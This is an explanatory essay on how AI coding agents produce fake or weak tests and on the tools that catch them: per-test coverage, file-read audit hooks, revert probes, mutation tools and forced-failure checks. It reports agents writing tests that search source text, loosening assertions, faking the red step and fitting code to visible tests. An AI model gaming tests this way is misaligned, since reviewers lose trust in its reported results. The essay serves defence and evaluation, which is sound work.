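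In everyday use, OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely in the cloud. 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. These numbers suggest that many of the comments were useful, but they don't measure how much the reviewer missed.

Trębacz and colleagues tested how many known problems the reviewer could find. The problems came from comments that an earlier reviewing model had made and people had confirmed, so the test would leave out any kind of problem that reviewers tend to overlook. When the reviewer had less computation, the share it found also fell faster on Codex's code than on people's code. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and OpenAI watches for signs that the model has learned to avoid its own checks. By late 2025 it had seen no such signs,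 though it had only indirect measures. OpenAI also warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

The reviewers in *VibeCheck* may also share a blind spot, because Tabassum and colleagues ran them all on one model. Bromley recommends a separate agent that only looks for bad tests, because he expects that people will soon stop reading code for more than 90% of their work. He calls this "very effective", based on his impression as a programmer rather than a measurement.

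There is little reason to trust human reviewers either. Maintainers merged most of the pull requests whose tests Banik and colleagues rated entirely weak. Some maintainers may have noticed the weak tests and not minded, but ordinary review evidently doesn't keep many of them out.

The most direct evidence against relying on reading comes from *Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* (2026), a software vendor's evaluation of two test suites written by an AI agent. The evaluators couldn't tell which suite was stronger from the quality of its test code, the number of tests or a passing run. They found out by running both suites on versions of the product with known bugs. How many bugs a suite catches is harder to judge by eye than whether a test contains a call, but a reviewer who approves tests because they look tidy would also have failed to identify the stronger suite.

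## The case for catching fake tests by running them and breaking the code

The vendor's evaluators got their answer by running both suites on faulty versions of the product, and many programmers would say that this is the only way to tell whether a test works. A fake test never executes the code under test, so the direct way to find one is to run it and record what executes. Someone reading a test can only predict what it will execute, and a helper function or a shared set-up file can make that prediction wrong. NemoClaw's scanner had to follow text through helpers and nested calls, but a log of a test run can show that the test opened `fees.py`, whichever helper opened it.

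Floyd also argues, in *Your Tests Pass. So What?*, that people who have a second agent check the first agent's tests then need a reason to trust the second agent, and that adding a third only repeats the problem. Breaking the code on purpose avoids this, because they can see whether the tests fail. The free tool unfaked is similar in that it uses no language model and provides a command that reproduces its findings.

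### Coverage of one test at a time

The simplest experiment is to run one test alone and measure how much of `fees.py` it executes.

| Test, run alone | Statements executed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| source-text test | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| source-text test that imports `late_fee` for show | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| test that mocks `late_fee` | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| behavioural test | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Importing a Python file runs its `def` lines, so a rule that accepts any coverage above 0% would accept a test that only imports the file. A higher threshold doesn't help much. In a file of ten functions with one-line bodies, the import executes 10 of the 20 statements, or 50%. A better rule ignores the `def` line and requires the test to execute at least one line in the function's body.

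Running every test separately takes a long time, but coverage tools can record in a single run which test executed each line. pytest-cov, a plugin for pytest, does this with the option `--cov-context=test`. It labels each record with the test's name and phase, which is "setup", "run" or "teardown". In Coverage.py, the underlying library that provides the label, it starts out empty. Imports at the top of a test file run before any test begins, so the `def` line of an imported function is usually not linked to a test. It is linked to one only if that test does the import itself.

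After a run with that option, a short script can list the tests that executed the body of `late_fee`, which is on lines 2 to 4:

```python
from pathlib import Path
from coverage import CoverageData

data = CoverageData()
data.read()
tests = data.contexts_by_lineno(str(Path("fees.py").resolve()))
print({t for line in (2, 3, 4) for t in tests.get(line, [])
       if t.endswith("|run")})
```

People who would rather look at a page than write a script can use the commands in Willison's *pytest coverage with context* to produce a report that shows the source code with the tests that ran each line.

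A test of `late_fee` that is missing from the list is usually fake, skipped or misnamed. A real test can also be missing if it starts the program in a separate process that the coverage tool doesn't measure, or if `late_fee` returns a cached result from an earlier call with the same inputs instead of running its body.

Being on the list proves less. The list includes the test from the last section that calls `late_fee(31, 200)`, ignores the fee and then searches the source. It also includes any large test that runs `late_fee` while checking something else.

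### Logging which tests read the source

Python can also report every file that a program opens. An audit hook is a function that Python calls at certain events, and opening a file is one of them. This `conftest.py`, a set-up file that pytest loads before the tests, notes each time a test opens `fees.py`:

```python
import linecache, os, sys
import pytest

PRODUCT = {os.path.abspath("fees.py")}
IMPORTER = "<frozen importlib._bootstrap_external>"
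current, reads = None, []

def log_open(event, args):
    if event == "open" and current and isinstance(args[0], str):
        caller = sys._getframe(1).f_code.co_filename
        if os.path.abspath(args[0]) in PRODUCT and caller != IMPORTER:
            reads.append((current, args[0]))

sys.addaudithook(log_open)

@pytest.hookimpl(wrapper=True)
def pytest_runtest_call(item):
    global current
    linecache.clearcache()
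    current = item.nodeid
    try:
        return (yield)
    finally:
        current = None

def pytest_terminal_summary(terminalreporter):
    for test, path in reads:
        terminalreporter.write_line(f"{test} read {path}")
```

The difficulty is that an ordinary import may open `fees.py` as well. Two things in the code keep imports out of the log. `current` is empty until a test starts, so imports at the top of a test file don't count. For an import inside a test, the hook looks at which code asked for the file. If it was Python's own import machinery, the hook ignores the event. (Often there is no event to ignore, because Python imports from a compiled copy in `__pycache__` when it has an up-to-date one.)

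The call to `clearcache` is needed for tests that use `inspect.getsource`. Python caches the source text that this function reads, so without the call, a second such test would get the text from the cache and never open the file.

This log covers tests that got past the linter rule by reading the source through a helper. It misses tests that get the source text directly from the import machinery, because the hook can't distinguish that from an import. It also misses reads by other processes, such as a `grep` in a shell script. On Linux, `strace -f -e trace=openat` lists the files that a command and its child processes open.

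A log entry doesn't prove that a test is fake, since a formatter's test may have good reason to open `fees.py`, and so may code that prints an error with the offending line. The log is most useful alongside the coverage records. If a test opened `fees.py` but executed none of its functions, it is almost certainly a source-text test, and a reviewer only has to decide whether it was meant to check the text. If the test neither opened the file nor executed any of its functions, it probably tests a copy, a constant or a mock.

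### Deleting the function, reverting the change, and watching the test fail first

Three popular checks flag a test if it still passes when the code is missing. They work well on fake tests that don't depend on the code at all, but all three miss source-text tests, which fail when there is no source to read.

The "golden rule" in SkillsMP's *Accurate Testing*, a set of instructions for coding agents, is that a test is worthless if it would still pass after someone deleted the production code it targets. Deleting `late_fee` exposes the tests of constants and of copied logic, which still pass. But the source-text test fails, as the behavioural test does, because the text it searches for is gone, and the test that mocks `late_fee` fails because `patch` has nothing to replace.

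The same instructions require every test file to import the production function, so deleting the function breaks the import and makes every test in the file fail, including `assert True`. SkillsMP intends the deletion as a mental check, and someone who thinks about why the test would fail can see that the broken import is the cause. A script that only counts failures can't distinguish `assert True` from a test that runs the function.

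#### The revert check

The revert check undoes the code change, keeps the new tests and confirms that they fail. Suppose an agent has corrected `days >= 30` to `days > 30`. On the old code, `late_fee(30, 200)` returns 10.0 instead of 0, so the behavioural test fails. The source-text test also fails, because its pattern doesn't match `days >= 30`. Both tests pass once the correction is restored. The check would catch a source-text test only if it searched for something the correction didn't change, such as "0.05", because that test would pass on both versions.

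Researchers use the same comparison to grade tests. In *SWT-Bench*, a benchmark by Mündler, Müller and colleagues, a model gets a project and a description of a bug, and has to write tests that reproduce the bug. A test counts as reproducing the bug if it fails on the original code and passes after the official fix. One example is a function that should accept only alphanumeric names but also accepts names that end in a newline. A test that `isValid("name\n")` is false fails before the fix and passes after it, so it counts. A test that `isValid("name")` is true earns nothing, because it passes both times.

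The rule is harder to game in that benchmark than in ordinary use, because the model never sees the official fix. To pass with a source-text test, it would have to guess the wording of code somebody else wrote, whereas an agent that has just written the fix itself already knows the wording.

Mündler and colleagues also measure change coverage, which would expose a source-text test either way. It is the share of the fix's removed and added executable lines that the new tests run, over and above what the existing tests already did. Correcting `>=` to `>` removes one line and adds one. The behavioural test runs both, each in its own version of the code, and scores 100%, while the source-text test runs neither and scores 0%.

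The revert check has proved useful on real bugs. The precision of SWE-agent, a coding agent, more than doubled when counting only fixes that turned its own tests from failing to passing. That is good evidence that a failure on the old code is a useful signal, at least on average. But the benchmark judges tests as a set, which succeeds if at least one test goes from failing to passing and none fails after the fix. A set with one real test and ten that only check constants could therefore succeed.

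Watching a new test fail before writing the code is the same check as reverting the code afterward, and it has the same weakness. It shows that the test can fail, but not that the test depends on what the function does, as with Aveloxis' search for `MAX(created_at)`.

#### What unfaked checks

unfaked automates the revert check and adds some static ones. It is meant to run as soon as an agent reports that it has finished.

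| Group | What it reports |
|---|---|
| hollow tests | empty tests, `assert True`, an expression compared with itself, no assertion at all, a value that the test gave to a mock and then read back |
| revert probe | new tests that still pass on the old code |
| neutered checks | an exact assertion replaced by a vague one, an expected value edited when nothing outside the tests changed, new skips, newly silenced errors and warnings |
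| loose ends | uncommitted files, edits outside the task, a commit message that claims tests when no test file changed |

By default, the tool runs only the static checks, which took 222 milliseconds on one real repository. The `--deep` option adds the revert probe for Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. In the tool's included demonstration, an agent has added five tests for a function that splits a list into pages, and three of them still pass with the change undone.

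Of the late-fee tests, the probe would report those of constants and copied logic but accept the source-text test for the corrected comparison. Nothing in the other groups describes a search of source text. If the function is entirely new, the results could even favour the source-text test over the behavioural one. The behavioural test gets no verdict, because unfaked gives none when the tests import something that the change introduced. A source-text test in its own file imports nothing, so it can run on the old code, where it fails as the probe requires of a real test.

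As unfaked's documentation notes, a new test that passes on the old code may still be good, for instance if it covers behaviour that already worked. The documentation reports no false alarms of the most serious grade in eight commits from three repositories, a small sample chosen by the tool's maker, and gives no figure for bad tests missed. It also gives conflicting accounts of whether the probe works in a temporary copy or edits the working files and then restores them, so it would be prudent to commit everything first.

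### Where mutation tools put their mutants

Mutation testing changes one detail of the code and leaves the rest in place, so it seems like the obvious way to catch fake tests. But fake tests may still look real, depending on where the tool puts the changed code. Suppose a tool makes five mutants of `late_fee` and writes each in turn to the `fees.py` that the tests read.

| Mutant | Source-text test | Behavioural test |
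|---|---|---|
| `days >= 30` | fails | fails |
| `days > 31` | fails | fails |
| `balance / 0.05` | passes | fails |
| `balance * 1.05` | fails | fails |
| `return 1` on the last line | passes | fails |

A tool counts a mutant as "killed" when at least one test fails on it. The source-text test kills three of the five by text matching, so it scores 60% without running the function. If the tool changes the code only in memory, the source file is unchanged and the same test kills none. The behavioural test kills all five either way.

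The documentation of the common tools settles which kind each one is.

| Tool | Language | Where the mutant is | Can a text match kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT | Java | compiled code in memory | no |
| Mutmut, version 3 | Python | a copied file that holds the original and all the mutants | no |
| Stryker, from version 4 | JavaScript, TypeScript | a copied file that holds the original and all the mutants | no |
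| Mutatest | Python 3.7 and 3.8 | compiled files in `__pycache__` | no |
| Cosmic Ray | Python | the source file, one mutant at a time | yes |

PIT writes its mutants to disk only if the user turns on an export feature, and then only to the report directory. According to Mutmut's *Architecture*, the mutated file contains every version of the code, and an environment variable selects the one that runs. Jansen (2020), in *Announcing Stryker 4.0*, describes the same arrangement and calls it mutation switching. A test that reads such a file as text finds the same text whichever mutant is active. Older versions of Stryker made a separate copy of the source for each mutant, so a test that matched text could have killed one.

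Cosmic Ray's *Implementation* describes the opposite approach, in which the tool writes a mutant to disk, runs the tests and moves on to the next mutant. Floyd's teaching script does the same. Even Mutmut has a command, `mutmut apply`, that writes a chosen mutant into the real file. If someone then runs the tests by hand, a test can kill the mutant just by matching the source text.

Mutation tools that record coverage usually don't run the source-text test against the mutants. PIT discards every test that doesn't execute the mutated line, and Stryker's *Configuration* describes the same behavior as the default. If the source-text test is the only test of `late_fee`, both tools report that its mutants have no coverage, which is a clear warning. Mutmut by default mutates only functions that the tests call, so `late_fee` should produce no survivors, and a reader would have to notice that the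 function was missing from the results.

The mutation score has a bigger limitation, because it describes the whole suite. A suite with both the source-text test and the behavioural one kills five mutants out of five, and the score doesn't show that one test contributed nothing. To find that test, the tool has to record every test that fails on each mutant, but most tools stop at the first failure to save time. Stryker's `disableBail` option makes it run the remaining tests, and its documentation recommends this for finding tests that never kill a mutant. On one of Stryker's own packages, this increased the run time from 2 minutes 33 seconds to 2 minutes 45 seconds.

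### Forcing the function to fail

The forced-failure check needs no special tool. It makes the function return a wrong value and leaves the rest of its text alone:

```python
def late_fee(days, balance):
    return -1.0
    if days > 30:
        return balance * 0.05
    return 0
```

A late fee is never negative, so no correct test expects -1.0. As with the forgotten `return 0`, the behavioural test fails and the source-text test passes. The tests of constants, copied logic and mocks pass too.

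The choice of wrong value matters because, with `return 0`, a real test that checks only `late_fee(30, 200) == 0` would pass and look fake. A function that returns nothing and writes to a database needs a bare `return`, so that it skips the write.

Making a function raise an error, and separately making it return a wrong value, distinguishes fake tests from weak ones as defined here. A test that still passes when the function raises an error is fake, unless the test catches the error itself. A test that fails on the error but passes on the wrong value is weak. For example, `assert late_fee(31, 200) is not None` is weak because it fails if `late_fee` raises an error but passes if it returns -1.0.

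Skipped and misnamed tests neither pass nor fail, so a script should list every function that looks like a test and check that each one fails when the code is broken.

Another way to break the function is to leave the file alone and replace the function's compiled code in memory, by assigning to `late_fee.__code__`. This catches even a test that compares the whole file with a stored copy, which would fail on the inserted line and so look real. But `inspect.getsource` uses the compiled code to find the source, so it would return the replacement's text, and a source-text test that uses it would fail and look real. The inserted line works better for that kind of test.

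Breaking the code also works for files with no functions. To check the test that looks for `.late-fee { color: red; }` in `fees.css`, you can add a later rule that turns the fee grey. The test still passes because the red rule is still in the file, even though the page is now wrong.

Some tools already do something similar. Before testing individual mutants, Mutmut makes every mutant raise an exception and runs all the tests. It only requires at least one test to fail, to confirm that Mutmut itself is working, but the tests that still pass could be listed as possible fakes. cargo-mutants' *Generating mutants* describes replacing a whole Rust function body with a guessed value of the right type. This is close to the forced-failure check, except that it removes the original text, so a source-text test that reads the changed file would fail and be mistaken for a test that runs the code.

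#### A harmless rewrite

The complementary check changes the wording and keeps the behaviour:

```python
def late_fee(days_late, balance):
    if days_late > 30:
        return balance * (1 / 20)
    return 0
```

Now the results are reversed. The behavioural test passes, and the source-text test fails because the source no longer contains `days > 30` or "0.05". Renaming `days` alone would make this test fail, but not one that searches only for "0.05". Writing the rate as 1/20 makes that one fail too, along with the version that searches for the constant in a syntax tree. Renaming `days` is harmless only if no caller passes the argument by name, as in `late_fee(days=31, balance=200)`.

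Together the two checks show what a test depends on.

| | Fails on the harmless rewrite | Passes on the harmless rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails on the forced failure** | depends on wording and behaviour | depends on behaviour |
| **Passes on the forced failure** | depends on wording | depends on neither |

The behavioural test belongs at the top right and the source-text test at the bottom left. Tests of constants, copies and mocks belong at the bottom right. A test at the top left may call the function and check the fee but also search the source. Deleting the search fixes that test.

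### What coverage and mutation scores leave out

A test that fails when `late_fee` returns -1.0 may still check very little. For example, `assert late_fee(31, 200) >= 0` would reject -1.0 but accept 0.1. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined what such gaps have in common. They had four models write tests for 895 complex Java functions using four generation methods, which produced 14,320 test files.

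Only 10,329 of the files, or 72.1%, were suitable for further analysis. Of the rest, 1,437 didn't compile, and 1,384 failed or crashed when run on code that the study assumed to be correct. Another 97 didn't fit any category.

The remaining 1,073 were fake tests. Panta, a test-writing tool and one of the four methods, produced a placeholder in 30% of its files, with `assertTrue(true)` as the only assertion. These placeholders compile and may pass, so a count of passing tests could have included them. They come from the tool's fixed template, so they aren't evidence that a model generated a fake test itself.

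Shi and colleagues broke specific parts of each function and checked whether an assertion in the usable tests then failed. A test that merely crashed got no credit. They compared these results with PIT's ordinary ones.

| Part of the function | Share killed, according to PIT | Score in the targeted check |
|---|---|---|
| `if` conditions | 92.7% | 44.8% |
| default branches of `switch` statements | 44.9% | 31.2% |
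| `catch` blocks, which handle errors | 44.5% | 10.0% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. For an `if`, the targeted check forces the condition to be always true and then always false, and gives full credit only to tests that fail both times. PIT's column gives credit for any kill. PIT also made mutants for only 45% of `catch` blocks, perhaps the easier ones, while the targeted check covered 85%. PIT's figures aren't wrong, but treating 44.5% as the share of error handling that the tests protect would be far too optimistic.

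Assertions on returned values did well, with an average score of 84.2%, but they were weaker on objects with several fields. When the researchers kept the object and replaced its contents with defaults, the tests failed in only 53 of 163 cases. Most of those tests would pass the forced-failure check, since they fail when the function returns something grossly wrong.

Inputs showed a similar pattern. The tests tried true and false for more than 93% of the parameters that take them, but negative numbers for only 23.8% and null for 34.8%. These low figures may slightly understate the tests' coverage, because the method expects a negative input for every numeric parameter, whether or not one makes sense, and it couldn't work out the value of 29.3% of the arguments. The study also uses single functions taken out of their projects, so its results apply more to models writing tests on request than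 to agents working in a repository.

Floyd found a gap of the same kind in his own code. He planted 105 faults in an 822-line module with 21 passing tests, and the tests caught 38. Of the 67 that survived, 49 were in code that no test ran, so they would have shown up in a coverage report. The other 18 were on lines that the tests ran. Most of these were in a function that counts the week's promotions, and its only test checked that the count was a non-negative integer. Changing one sign made the function search a week into the future and count nothing, but the test still passed.

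He gave that one surviving mutant to an agent, which wrote a test that sets up a single item from the past week and checks that the count is exactly one. The new test fails when the sign is wrong. But he warns that an agent asked to kill mutants tends to compute its expected values from the current code. If the code charges the wrong rate, a test written that way will check for the wrong rate and can still kill every mutant. Breaking the code can't reveal this, because all these checks are based on what the code does now, so someone still has to compare the expected values with the rule.

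### Costs, equivalent mutants and unstable tests

Suppose a project has 300 functions and a test suite that takes one minute to run. Recording coverage per test takes one run of the suite, though that run may be slower than usual. Forcing each function to fail in turn takes 300 runs, or five hours. Mutation testing with ten mutants per function takes 3,000 runs, or 50 hours, if the tool runs every test on every mutant.

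In practice the checks take less time. Tools that record which tests execute which lines can skip the tests that don't reach the mutated line, and Jansen estimates that this usually makes Stryker 40% to 60% faster. Starting the test runner also takes time. According to the documentation of irradiate, another mutation tool for Python, starting pytest takes a quarter of a second per mutant, or 125 seconds for 500 mutants. Irradiate avoids this by keeping one process running. PIT's advice is to test only the code that has changed. For an agent's pull request that changes two functions, the forced-failure check then takes two runs.

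Breaking all 300 functions at once takes a single run, and any test that still passes either executed none of them or didn't detect the change. But if a module calls a broken function as it loads, the import may fail, and then every test in the file fails regardless of what it checks.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. PIT's *Basic Concepts* gives the example of `i >= 1` and `i > 1` when `i` is always 2. In `late_fee`, changing `days > 30` to `days >= 31` changes nothing if days are whole numbers. These equivalent mutants lower the score, and someone has to inspect each one to recognise it. Floyd advises that if you can't name an input that exposes the mutant, you may let it survive with a comment. The forced-failure check avoids the problem because whoever runs it picks a value that is plainly wrong.

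Unstable tests cause problems for every method here, because they all use test failures as evidence. Mündler and colleagues had to exclude 311 of their 2,294 bugs because the official tests didn't pass reliably even on the fixed code, mostly because of flaky test suites, faulty setups and timeouts. PIT can misclassify a slow test as an infinite loop, so its results may differ slightly between runs.

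A fake test that fails one time in ten for unrelated reasons has a 10% chance of failing during a forced-failure check and being mistaken for a real test. Requiring three failures in a row reduces that chance to 0.1%, if the failures are independent. The test should also pass on the unbroken code first, and Floyd's script won't start if it doesn't.

Finally, whoever breaks the code has to restore it. It is safest to break a temporary copy of the project, so that `return -1.0` can't end up in a commit.

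### Results for the late-fee tests

The table applies each check to the late-fee tests. "Caught" means the check exposes a bad test, and "missed" means it classifies the test as good. The tests of copies and constants import no product code, and the last two source-text tests search only for "0.05". The mutation rows use the five mutants above and assume the tool records which mutants each test kills.

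| Check | Source-text test | Same, with an import for show | Copy or constants | Mock of `late_fee` | Calls `late_fee` for show, then searches | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coverage above 0% | caught | missed | caught | missed | missed | accepted |
| a line of the body runs | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed | accepted |
| log of source reads | caught | caught | missed | missed | caught | accepted |
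| delete the function, or revert the commit that added it | missed | missed | caught | missed | missed | accepted |
| revert the correction of `>=` to `>` | missed | caught | caught | caught | caught | accepted |
| mutants in the source file | missed | missed | caught | caught | missed | accepted |
| mutants in memory | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught | accepted |
| forced error | caught | caught | caught | caught | missed | accepted |
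| forced wrong value | caught | caught | caught | caught | caught | accepted |
| harmless rewrite | caught | caught | missed | missed | caught | accepted |

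## The case for changing the instructions and who writes the tests

The checks in the last two sections apply only to tests that already exist. If a check rejects the test of `late_fee`, the function still has no good test, and someone has to ask the agent for another. Getting a real test the first time would make both the check and the second attempt unnecessary. People who favour prevention propose giving agents more precise instructions, having someone other than the code's author write the tests, or asking agents for fewer tests.

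### A more precise instruction

"Write tests for every change" leaves the agent to choose the behaviour, the inputs, the expected values and the kind of test. An instruction for `late_fee` could settle all of these:

```text
1. A payment more than 30 days late incurs a fee of 5% of the balance.
   Otherwise the fee is 0.
2. Call late_fee and check these results: (31, 200) gives 10.0,
   (31, 400) gives 20.0, (30, 200) gives 0.
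3. Tests must not read, search or parse the project's source files,
   or replace late_fee with a mock.
4. Do not edit, skip or delete existing tests.
5. If you can't run the code, write no test. Report "not testable here"
   and name what is missing.
```

Line 1 states the rule in words. Without it, the agent has to infer the rule from `fees.py` and may copy a mistake from the code into the test.

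Line 2 gives the inputs and the answers, which anyone can work out by hand. The inputs 31 and 30 lie on either side of the limit, and the balance of 400 rules out a fixed fee of 10.0. This line takes the most effort to write, but it leaves the agent little reason to search the source because a real test is now easier to write.

Line 3 forbids all source-text tests and any test that mocks the code it is meant to test. A project with a licence check would have to move that check to a linter or name it here as an exception.

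Line 4 stops the agent from making a failing test pass by loosening it.

Line 5 gives the agent an acceptable way to finish when it can't run the code. In the earlier example of the red late fee, the agent could report that it has no browser instead of searching `fees.css` for `color: red`. An agent might use this option to avoid work, so it has to name what is missing. "Not testable here: no database" would be plainly false for `late_fee`. Vaughan, in *Why 'Always Run Tests' in AGENTS.md Makes Things Worse*, suggests a similar option for failing tests, in which the agent stops after three attempts at a fix and reports which tests failed and what it tried.

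The closest evidence on whether such instructions work concerns a different one, which tells the agent to write its tests first.

### Telling agents to write the test first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes a test, watches it fail ("red"), writes code until the test passes ("green") and then tidies up. In *Red/green TDD*, Willison recommends the short prompt "Use red/green TDD" and says that every good model understands it. He insists on the red step because a test that passes before the change doesn't test the change.

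In *TDAD*, Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026) tried TDD instructions on 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. They counted regressions, meaning existing tests that passed before the agent's change and failed after it. In a third set-up, they added a map showing the agent which tests relate to which source files.

| | Ordinary prompt | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
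|---|---|---|---|
| Issues solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Issues where the agent changed any code | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Existing tests broken | 562 of 9,245 (6.08%) | 799 of 8,040 (9.94%) | 155 of 8,536 (1.82%) |
| Changes that broke at least one test | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Changes that broke every test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

A few very bad changes account for the rise from 6.08% to 9.94%, so it is not strong evidence against TDD instructions. One change can break hundreds of tests at once. Four changes that broke every test account for 683 of the 799 tests broken with the TDD instructions, and two such changes account for 402 of the 562 broken with the ordinary prompt. Without these six changes, the rates are about 1.6% with the instructions and 1.8% with the ordinary prompt.

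Leaving out the worst results after the fact is not a fair way to compare prompts, so this doesn't show that the instructions help, only that the increase depends on a few results. Two of the four bad changes were also on issues where the agent with the ordinary prompt changed nothing, and so couldn't break anything. The share of changes that broke at least one test rose by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance with so few issues.

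Alonso and colleagues suggest that the long instructions crowded useful information out of the model's limited context, and that agents following them attempted more ambitious changes. They ran no significance tests and warn that larger models may not behave the same way. The instructions were about writing tests first, and the set-up with the fewest broken tests explicitly told the agent to run the related ones, so Vaughan misreads the result as evidence that "always run tests" makes agents worse.

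Alonso and colleagues didn't examine the tests that the agent wrote, which is the more basic limitation for learning about fake tests. An agent could add a source-text test for every issue without breaking any existing tests, so the regression rate would not change.

#### Tests that fail for the wrong reason

According to Please Engage's *Dual-loop BDD is the new Red-green TDD* (2026), a developer's blog post, Claude Code responds to the red/green prompt by writing most or all of the tests at once. It runs the tests, which fail, and then writes the code. If some tests still fail, it may change the tests and the code in a single step.

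The early failures prove very little, because they happen for trivial reasons such as a function that doesn't exist yet. Even `assert True` fails when the import is broken, just as it does when someone deletes `late_fee`.

A programmer in an online discussion describes the opposite failure, in which an agent told to use red/green TDD wrote tests that passed immediately, concluded that someone had already fixed the issue, and moved on. Another complains about an agent that was told to build a screen with a "Send" button. The agent wrote a test that the button exists, watched the test fail, and added the button. It followed the steps correctly but never tested whether pressing the button sends anything.

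Agents may also fail to follow TDD when asked to. In Luu's trials, where the TDD prompt did worse than average, agents had a failing test before writing substantial code in only 67 of 160 runs.

*TDD inside the agent loop*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a small trial of the same idea. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several small programs, with and without TDD instructions, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked the results without knowing which were which. A program written with TDD came first in one of five batches. On the medium-sized task, the reported mutation scores ranged from 77% to 90% with TDD, while the two runs without it scored 84% and 90%. The TDD runs used roughly 3 to 8.5 times as many tokens, although many were cheap re-reads of earlier text.

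The trial is too small to show that TDD makes agents worse, especially as the three medium batches all reused the same two runs without TDD. But it found no benefit to set against the cost, and agents sometimes skipped or faked the red step. Some tests also got their expected value by running the same code again, which for `late_fee` would look like this:

```python
assert late_fee(31, 200) == late_fee(31, 200)
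```

This test runs the function, but it passes whatever the fee is.

A stub would make the red step more useful. Before writing any tests, the agent creates a version of the function that can only be wrong:

```python
def late_fee(days, balance):
    return -1.0
```

Now the import works, `assert True` passes, and so does the test that compares `late_fee` with itself. The behavioural test fails because -1.0 is not 10.0. The source-text test also fails, because the file doesn't contain `days > 30` yet. Only the error messages distinguish the two failures, so either someone has to read them or the harness has to break the function again after the agent writes the real code.

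### Separating the test writer from the coding agent

An agent that writes both the code and its tests can adjust either one to fit the other. Separation takes away that freedom:

1. The test writer, who may be a person or a second agent, receives the rule and the function's name and arguments. The body of `late_fee` stays out of reach.
2. The test writer produces the tests, and the harness stores them where the coding agent can't change them.
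3. The coding agent writes `late_fee`.
4. The harness runs the tests and records which version of the code it ran them on and what happened.

The harness has to stop the agent from editing the tests, because the agent can ignore an instruction not to. When Alonso and colleagues had Claude Code repeatedly modify their own tool to improve its score, they made the scoring script read-only and recorded its checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

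Separating the test writer from the coding agent keeps the agent from loosening an assertion when a test fails, and keeps the test writer from copying expected values from the code. If the code charges 6% where the rule is 5%, a test writer who has seen only the rule will still expect the correct value, 10.0.

Separating the test writer from the coding agent also makes source-text tests harder to write, since the test writer would have to guess whether the code will contain `days > 30` or `30 < days`. But a test writer that can open `fees.py` can still assert that the file contains "0.05". Even one that has never seen the file could guess "0.05", and a coding agent that reads the test could satisfy it with a comment. The ban on reading source files is therefore still necessary.

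A coding agent that can read the real tests can write code to fit them, for example by returning 10.0 and 20.0 for exactly the inputs the tests use. Some developers hide the tests and show the agent only which ones passed, but many agents in the experiment by Ma and colleagues still wrote code to fit the tests when they saw only test names and results. The harness could also hold back a few tests until the agent has finished, such as one that checks that a payment 45 days late on a balance of 300 costs 15.0.

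Separation also doesn't help if both sides misunderstand the rule. If the specification says the fee applies "after 30 days", the test writer and the coding agent may both decide that day 30 counts. One programmer who uses separate agents considers such a shared mistake extraordinarily unlikely. I find that hard to believe when both agents run on the same model and read the same ambiguous sentence.

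The evidence that separation works is anecdotal. Several developers say in online discussions that it helps, but one who tried it found that tests still became useless as the code changed, and that a second model praised tests that only checked that the test set-up was correct.

Some tests also need to change for good reasons, such as when `late_fee` is renamed. The coding agent then has to ask the test writer to update them. One developer settles these disputes with a third agent that can see both the code and the test and decides which is wrong.

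#### A person as the test writer

People can take the test writer's role without writing test code. *TDD inside the agent loop* mentions that a person can describe test scenarios in ordinary language and let the agent turn them into code. It also describes "approved scenarios", an approach promoted by Ivett Ördög, in which a custom program shows test cases in a form that is easy to check. For the late fee, this might be a table:

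| Days late | Balance | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | 0 |
| 31 | 200 | 10.0 |
| 31 | 400 | 20.0 |

A person confirms the rows, and the program freezes them. If the code later produces a different fee, someone has to approve the new value or reject the change. An agent could still write a poor program to run the scenarios, so checking whether the tests execute the code is still useful. But no automatic check can replace getting the expected fees from a person who knows the rule.

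### Asking agents for fewer tests

Fake tests would also become rarer if agents wrote fewer tests. One developer describes a project that requires 100% coverage, so people have language models write large numbers of tests. Almost every change now breaks some of them, and people usually ask Claude to fix the tests.

The main evidence that agents could do without many of their tests comes from *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, which first appeared in February 2026. Six models worked on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness that gave them a command line and let them decide whether to write test files. The table shows the average number of assertions and informative print statements per issue, for issues where the model wrote a test file.

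| Model | Issues solved | Issues with a new test file | Assertions | Prints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | not analysed | not analysed |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

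GPT-5.2 solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5 while writing almost no test files. The models also wrote tests about as often on issues they failed to solve as on those they solved. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for 85% of its solved issues and 80% of its unsolved ones.

Across the five models that wrote many tests, prints outnumbered assertions by five to one. Most of the prints showed a value that the program had computed, as `print(late_fee(31, 200))` would. Such a line runs the code, and the agent can then serve as the test oracle for that run by reading the output and deciding whether 10.0 is right. If somebody commits the file, later runs will print a number that nobody checks, and the test will pass whatever the number is. More than half of the assertions compared a result with an exact expected value.

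The next table gives the details of the prompt experiment described earlier.

| Model | New prompt | Issues solved | 95% interval for the change | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write a test file | 359, then 359 | −2.8 to +2.8 points | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write a test file | 371, then 366 | −3.4 to +1.4 points | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no test files | 317, then 304 | −6.4 to +1.2 points | −49.0% |
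| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no test files | 300, then 291 | −5.8 to +2.2 points | −32.9% |

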